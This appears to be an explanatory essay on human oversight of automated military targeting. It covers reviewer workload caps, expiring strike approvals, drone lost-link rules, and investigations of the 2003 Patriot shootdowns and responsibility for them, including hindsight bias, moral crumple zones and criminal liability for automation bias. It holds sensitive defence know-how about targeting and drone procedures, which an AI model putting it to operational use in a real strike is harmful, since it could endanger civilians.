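The time a proper check takes determines the cap on targets per shift. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per target and works ten hours of a 12-hour shift can check 60. Three reviewers can check 180, so 200 is slightly too many for them. Reviewing 2,000 would take 34 people. Any proposal that nobody reaches must count as rejected, because otherwise proposals above the cap would become targets without review.

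Commanders will probably have the software rank the proposed targets so that reviewers see the most important ones. This is reasonable, but it means the ranking determines which targets people never look at. Reviewers could check a small random sample of the low-ranked targets to see whether the ranking makes sense.

Testers can also use the records to check whether the cap is working. If tests suggest that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong, a batch of 2,000 should contain about 200 errors. Reviewers who reject only 20 proposals can't have caught more than about 10 per cent of those errors. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence, because reviewers may be rejecting valid targets. Testers should therefore also plant false proposals, as in crew trials.

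Independent evidence would have helped most in the two Iran-war cases. A recent photograph might have revealed the school, and someone who read the original manifest might have corrected the report on the ship. A second chatbot reading the same documents would add little, as would a second classifier using the same radar, so reviewers need to know the origin and date of each piece of evidence.

Getting such evidence can take longer than the target stays in place. Uncrewed aircraft help because losing one doesn't put a crew at risk. Larry Lewis of CNA, as reported by Brookings, recommends accepting more risk to the aircraft in order to use "tactical patience" or move closer for a better look before deciding. A second drone could photograph a building for a few minutes before a strike. This works well for planned attacks, but it gives an enemy who is about to launch a rocket more time to do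 so.

An approval should expire, because evidence that was correct at review can be out of date when the weapon arrives. It should name the object, the area, the latest time for the attack and any condition that cancels it, such as "this truck, on this road, until 14:20, if nobody is within 50 metres". The right period depends on how quickly the scene changes. It might be 20 seconds for a truck in a busy street and several hours for a bunker far from any town.

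The evidence for striking a building needs two time limits. Evidence about what the building is may be good for months, but evidence about who is inside or nearby may be good for only minutes. A planner who renews the first limit without checking the second could hit the right building just as a bus stops outside.

Renewals also take up reviewers' time. If each of the 200 approvals in the example needs one full renewal during the shift, the time available for each review falls from about 11 minutes to less than six. Comparing a new picture with the old one may be quicker than repeating the full review, but the screen should require the reviewer to confirm what has changed instead of offering a "renew all" button.

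The choice of default for a lost link depends partly on whether the operator has already marked a target. Before then, the drone should climb to regain the signal and, if that fails, fly home or come down in an empty area that the operator chose before take-off. Once a target is marked, the drone could continue if it is still tracking the same object and the approval hasn't expired, and otherwise break off. If approval lasted 20 seconds, the drone in the earlier example would finish its 18-second approach even if jamming cut the link at the start, but a drone that had to circle for 20 minutes would not attack because its approval would have expired.

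This rule makes drones less useful, because an enemy could protect a whole position by jamming them before their operators find anything. But a drone that searches for its own targets would hit some that nobody approved. On an empty stretch of the front where every vehicle is military, a commander might reasonably accept a longer expiry. In a town, where an ambulance and a military van can look alike from above, the drone should break off as soon as the link fails unless it is already too close to turn away. Breaking off can also cause harm, because the drone still carries its explosive and has to come down somewhere.

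## Investigating an unintended engagement and assigning responsibility

When a missile hits something nobody meant to attack, senior officers and reporters will want to know within hours whose fault it was. Investigators should leave that question until last. Once they have a culprit in mind, they tend to collect evidence about that person and neglect the console, the training and the orders. A better order is:

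1. Preserve the logs, screen recordings and settings.
2. Work out, second by second, what each person could see and do.
3. Find the last point at which a human act could have changed the outcome.
4. Test whether another trained crew would have acted differently.
5. Only then judge anyone's conduct.

Investigators need to preserve evidence quickly because many systems overwrite old data, and restarting a console can erase its mode settings. They also need to compare clocks. If a battery's clock runs 20 seconds behind its battalion's, a launch that followed an order can appear to have come before it. Recordings are also more reliable than memories. For example, the Vincennes crew misremembered the airliner's altitude.

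The reconstruction should separate what people could see from what they noticed. An operator who missed a rising altitude reading on the screen may have been careless, tired or badly trained, but nobody can fairly blame an operator for not knowing about a flight plan that the console couldn't display.

The RAF's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown is a good model for this stage. According to the Ministry of Defence, it ran in parallel with the U.S. Army's investigations and had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The board also checked with an RAF missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft and had logged no fault. It found that the planners of the jet's route home hadn't taken account of where the Patriot missiles could reach, which an inquiry into the firing crew alone could easily have missed. Caplin (2004), the defence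 minister who presented the findings, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

The last chance for a person to change the outcome is the last moment when somebody had the information, authority and time to act. Investigators shouldn't assume that what happened then was the cause. That moment usually leaves the least time to act, and an earlier decision, such as what to name a command, may have been much easier to get right.

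Investigators can find out what another crew would have done by replaying the recorded tracks to crews who don't know how the event ended. They should mix these tracks with ordinary ones so that the crews don't expect a trick.

### The tactical director's reprimand

After the F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand from a general for the tactical director, whose order to ready the launchers had led to the launch. Such a reprimand can end an officer's career, though it isn't a criminal penalty. According to Hawley, the board reasoned that the director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an "obvious example of hindsight bias".

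Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, and believed they would have thought so without being told.

An investigator can guard against it by writing down what the director could have known at each moment beside what the board knew later.

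| Moment | What the director could know | What investigators learned later |
|---|---|---|
| A battery reports a missile | A computer has classified a track as a missile | Interference had created a false track |
| Another battery reports one too | A second report seems to confirm the first | The same interference may have caused both |
| The director orders launchers to ready | The launchers are on standby | The order would fire a missile |
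| The missiles are in flight | A battery has fired at a reported missile | The only thing there to hit was an F/A-18 |

The director also had very little time. The pilot, Nathan White, had less than ten seconds after he saw the launches, and the director probably didn't have much more. If the director took two seconds to notice the launch, four to suspect a mistake and three to give the order, and the battery took two to carry it out, the abort would have come 11 seconds after the launch.

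The board does have a case, though. The director hadn't meant to fire, so the launch itself was a sign that something had gone wrong. But a director who believed that an Iraqi missile was coming may have been relieved to see an interceptor go up. The strength of the board's case depends largely on how likely a reported missile was to be real. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (82 per cent) were against real missiles, but reporters in Kuwait heard of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 300, only about 3 per cent of tracks labelled as missiles were real. An officer thinking of Patriot's successes would have let the interceptors fly, but the false tracks would have given an officer who considered them good reason to stop the interceptors.

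Hawley doesn't describe the evidence the board considered sufficient, so it is impossible to be sure he is right. Replaying the event to other directors would have been the best way to settle the matter, but nothing in the public record suggests that the Army did so. The Army would have needed a fair number of directors, because even if none of ten had aborted the shot, the true share who would have done so could still be as high as 26 per cent. The nearest substitute is the Army's 2006 test, in which other crews made similar mistakes. That suggests many directors would have failed too. If so, the individual director is cleared, but the people who trained the crews bear more of the responsibility.

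Breaches of procedure may have been a better ground for discipline. According to NBC News, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, which counts against Hawley's view that the crews did what they had been trained to do. Someone who knowingly skips a procedure is at fault whether or not anyone dies, so judging that conduct requires no hindsight. But the published summary gave no details of the violations.

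The reprimand may never have been issued. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Either her command had rejected the board's recommendation, or she did not count a reprimand as disciplinary action.

### Four explanations of the same shootdowns

Investigators who ask why the Patriot shootdowns happened can choose between at least four explanations, and each points to a different remedy.

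| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The order to ready the launchers and the failure to abort | Two fatal mistakes by different crews within two weeks | Discipline, replace or retrain the person |
| Normal accidents | Interference, standby launchers and automatic mode combining on 2 April | Faults that testers had already found | Simplify the system, add slack, or stop using it |
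| Organisational reliability | Rote drills, inexperienced crews and misplaced confidence after 1991 | Crews with too little time or information to overrule the computer, however skilled | Build experience and wariness |
| Acquisition and software development | Known faults that nobody fixed before the war | The standby rule, which commanders introduced during it | Involve operators in design and fix faults early |

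Operator error does worst, because replacing the two crews would have left the next ones with the same computer, drills and orders.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. Perrow expected accidents in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Tight coupling calls for central control, which conflicts with a complex system's need for people on the spot who can improvise. The standby rule was meant to add some slack, but it created another hidden interaction.

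There were warnings before Patriot shot down the Tornado. *Machine Failing*, which argues for the acquisition explanation, points out that tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or told operators about it in training. Exercises had also shown that IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

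Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents, but he also reports that a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation thought Hawley's 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened". Both claims can be true if, as Hawley argues, experts can predict what kinds of error will occur but not when. The specialist may also have overrated the paper, because he read it after the shootdowns, when it was easy to spot the warnings that had come true. The same hindsight bias can make operators look more careless than they were.

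The acquisition explanation offers the best remedy for a known fault, but the evidence for it is limited. *Machine Failing* examines three accidents with systems developed the traditional way, and no such systems that avoided accidents. Its contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when demand overloaded the U.S. Air Force's flight-planning software and engineers worked with its users to fix the problem within 12 hours. That is impressive, but scheduling transport planes is very different from controlling a missile battery.

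The choice of explanation also affects where investigators look. According to *Machine Failing*, military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because their members are usually operators who don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis system.

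### The moral crumple zone

When an inquiry stops at the operator, the operator can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, one of whom pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.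 Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by that definition only the pilot can fail after the handover.

In a military case from 2017, the captain of the destroyer John S. McCain switched the navigation system to a backup mode in which several stations could take control of the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers, while nobody responsible for developing the software faced consequences. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

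Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is sudden and public, when the machine has worked as designed, and when the operator appears to have had a chance to step in.

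The 2003 shootdowns meet all those conditions, but the result was only partly what she would expect. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder rather than the Patriot crew, and announced no discipline over the F/A-18. The tactical director came closest to taking the blame. Sparing the operators did not shift attention to the designers, so an inquiry can end with nobody held responsible.

A serious objection is that blaming the system gives careless people an excuse. After the attack on the Stark, the captain blamed faulty radars, although two weapons posts were empty and an operator had silenced an alarm. Almost any mistake has an earlier cause in training or design, so an investigator who always looks for one will almost never hold an operator responsible. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't be.

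Someone who failed to act deserves some personal blame if they had the evidence, time, authority and training to do so, and less if they lacked any of these. Blaming a designer doesn't reduce the blame an operator deserves, because both can be at fault. But dismissing an operator doesn't change what the "ready" command does. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that blaming only the person who made the final decision may be unfair and may not lead to structural remedies.

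### When over-reliance becomes a crime

Criminal liability is harder to establish than grounds for a reprimand. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. The operator approves the attack in one version and declines to veto it in another. Whether the operator has committed a war crime depends mostly on what they knew and intended.

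The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who honestly believed the car was military didn't intend to attack civilians, and this mistake is a defence even if it was unreasonable, although a wildly unreasonable belief may make a court doubt that it was honest. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a wider standard, which included recklessness: knowing that something bad may happen and accepting the possibility. Negligence is wider still. It covers people who didn't see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen, and it is not enough for the ICC. Coco's analysis leads to roughly these results:

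| The operator | ICC standard | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the car is civilian and lets the attack continue | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| suspects a mistake and goes ahead anyway | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| never suspects a mistake, but should have checked | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| checks properly and finds nothing wrong | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

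Most over-reliance belongs in the third row, so it is rarely a war crime under existing international law. The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would help prosecutors with some cases in the second row. According to Coco, no ICC judgment has adopted the idea.

Under the standards, a commander who trains operators honestly about a system's error rate exposes them to more liability than one who hides it. An operator who knows that two in three alerts are false, and approves them all without looking, has accepted the risk of killing civilians and may be reckless, but one whose commander advertised the system as "98 per cent accurate" may never have considered the risk.

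Jovchevski and colleagues compare weak automation bias, the failure to check, to negligence, but they exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. They argue that if the Israeli officers who reviewed Lavender's targets had no time to verify them, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. More of the responsibility would then fall on whoever set the pace of the reviews.

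A court might still be unable to convict the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. But if the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias would close this gap by treating the machine's prohibited act as the crime, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law. The position is different for a commander who knows that a system is selecting ambulances and orders crews to keep using it, because that commander personally has guilty knowledge.

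States are easier to hold responsible. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state answers for all acts of its armed forces, so nobody has to prove a particular operator was guilty. In practice, the injured side often has to settle for money without an admission. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655 without accepting legal liability.

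Designers are the hardest to hold legally responsible. A programmer who deliberately wrote unlawful targets into the software could be guilty of a war crime, but a careless one almost certainly wouldn't be. Civil claims can fail as well. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed on Flight 655 against companies that had helped to build Aegis.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences that require only negligence, or no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. The threat of accountability might make operators check more carefully. Some early experiments support this, but it is disputed. Prosecutors might also go after the person at the console because that person is easy to identify, and the law would then create moral crumple zones of its own. A negligence offence would be fairer if the prosecution first had to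 prove that the operator had a real opportunity to check. It should also cover commanders who deny operators that opportunity.

### Reporting the shots that almost happened

A near miss is an unintended engagement that luck or a late intervention prevented. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they reveal a fault sooner. Suppose a computer labels a friendly jet as a missile once in 1,000 flights and crews catch 95 per cent of these mistakes. Over the 41,000 coalition flights in the first month of the 2003 war, there would be 41 false labels and about two lost jets. At that rate, the first false label would come on the first day and the first loss after about two weeks. Investigators could also use the 39 near misses to find out which checks had worked, which they can't learn from a shootdown.

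There were warnings before White's death in 2003. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns. About a week before he died, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Several things discourage people from reporting near misses and false tracks. An operator who almost fired on a friendly jet may expect punishment, and harsher criminal liability would increase that fear. A commander may record the event as a success because the crew caught the mistake. If false tracks appear hundreds of times, crews stop thinking they are worth reporting.

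Secrecy also delays the lessons from an investigation. Riggs (2004) complained in *Blue On Blue* that ten months after White's death, an Army investigation still concealed how it had happened. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary. But it announced its conclusions within seven weeks after a Navy pilot mistakenly bombed an observation post in Kuwait in March 2001, killing six people (Rhem, 2001, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*). That inquiry was probably simpler, since it took place in peacetime and mainly blamed the pilot, but a battery in combat can't wait 20 months for the findings.

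Civil aviation has a partial solution to the fear of punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation if they do so within ten days. A military version could protect people who report honest mistakes, but not those who deliberately break the rules. It would work best if safety investigators kept what people told them separate from any disciplinary case.

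Pilots and batteries should report to the same office, because a crew may not know that it has locked on to a friendly jet, and the pilot doesn't know what the crew's screen showed. A named official should also have to fix each reported fault by a certain date or explain in writing why not. People knew about Patriot's IFF problems before the war, so another report would have achieved little without that requirement.
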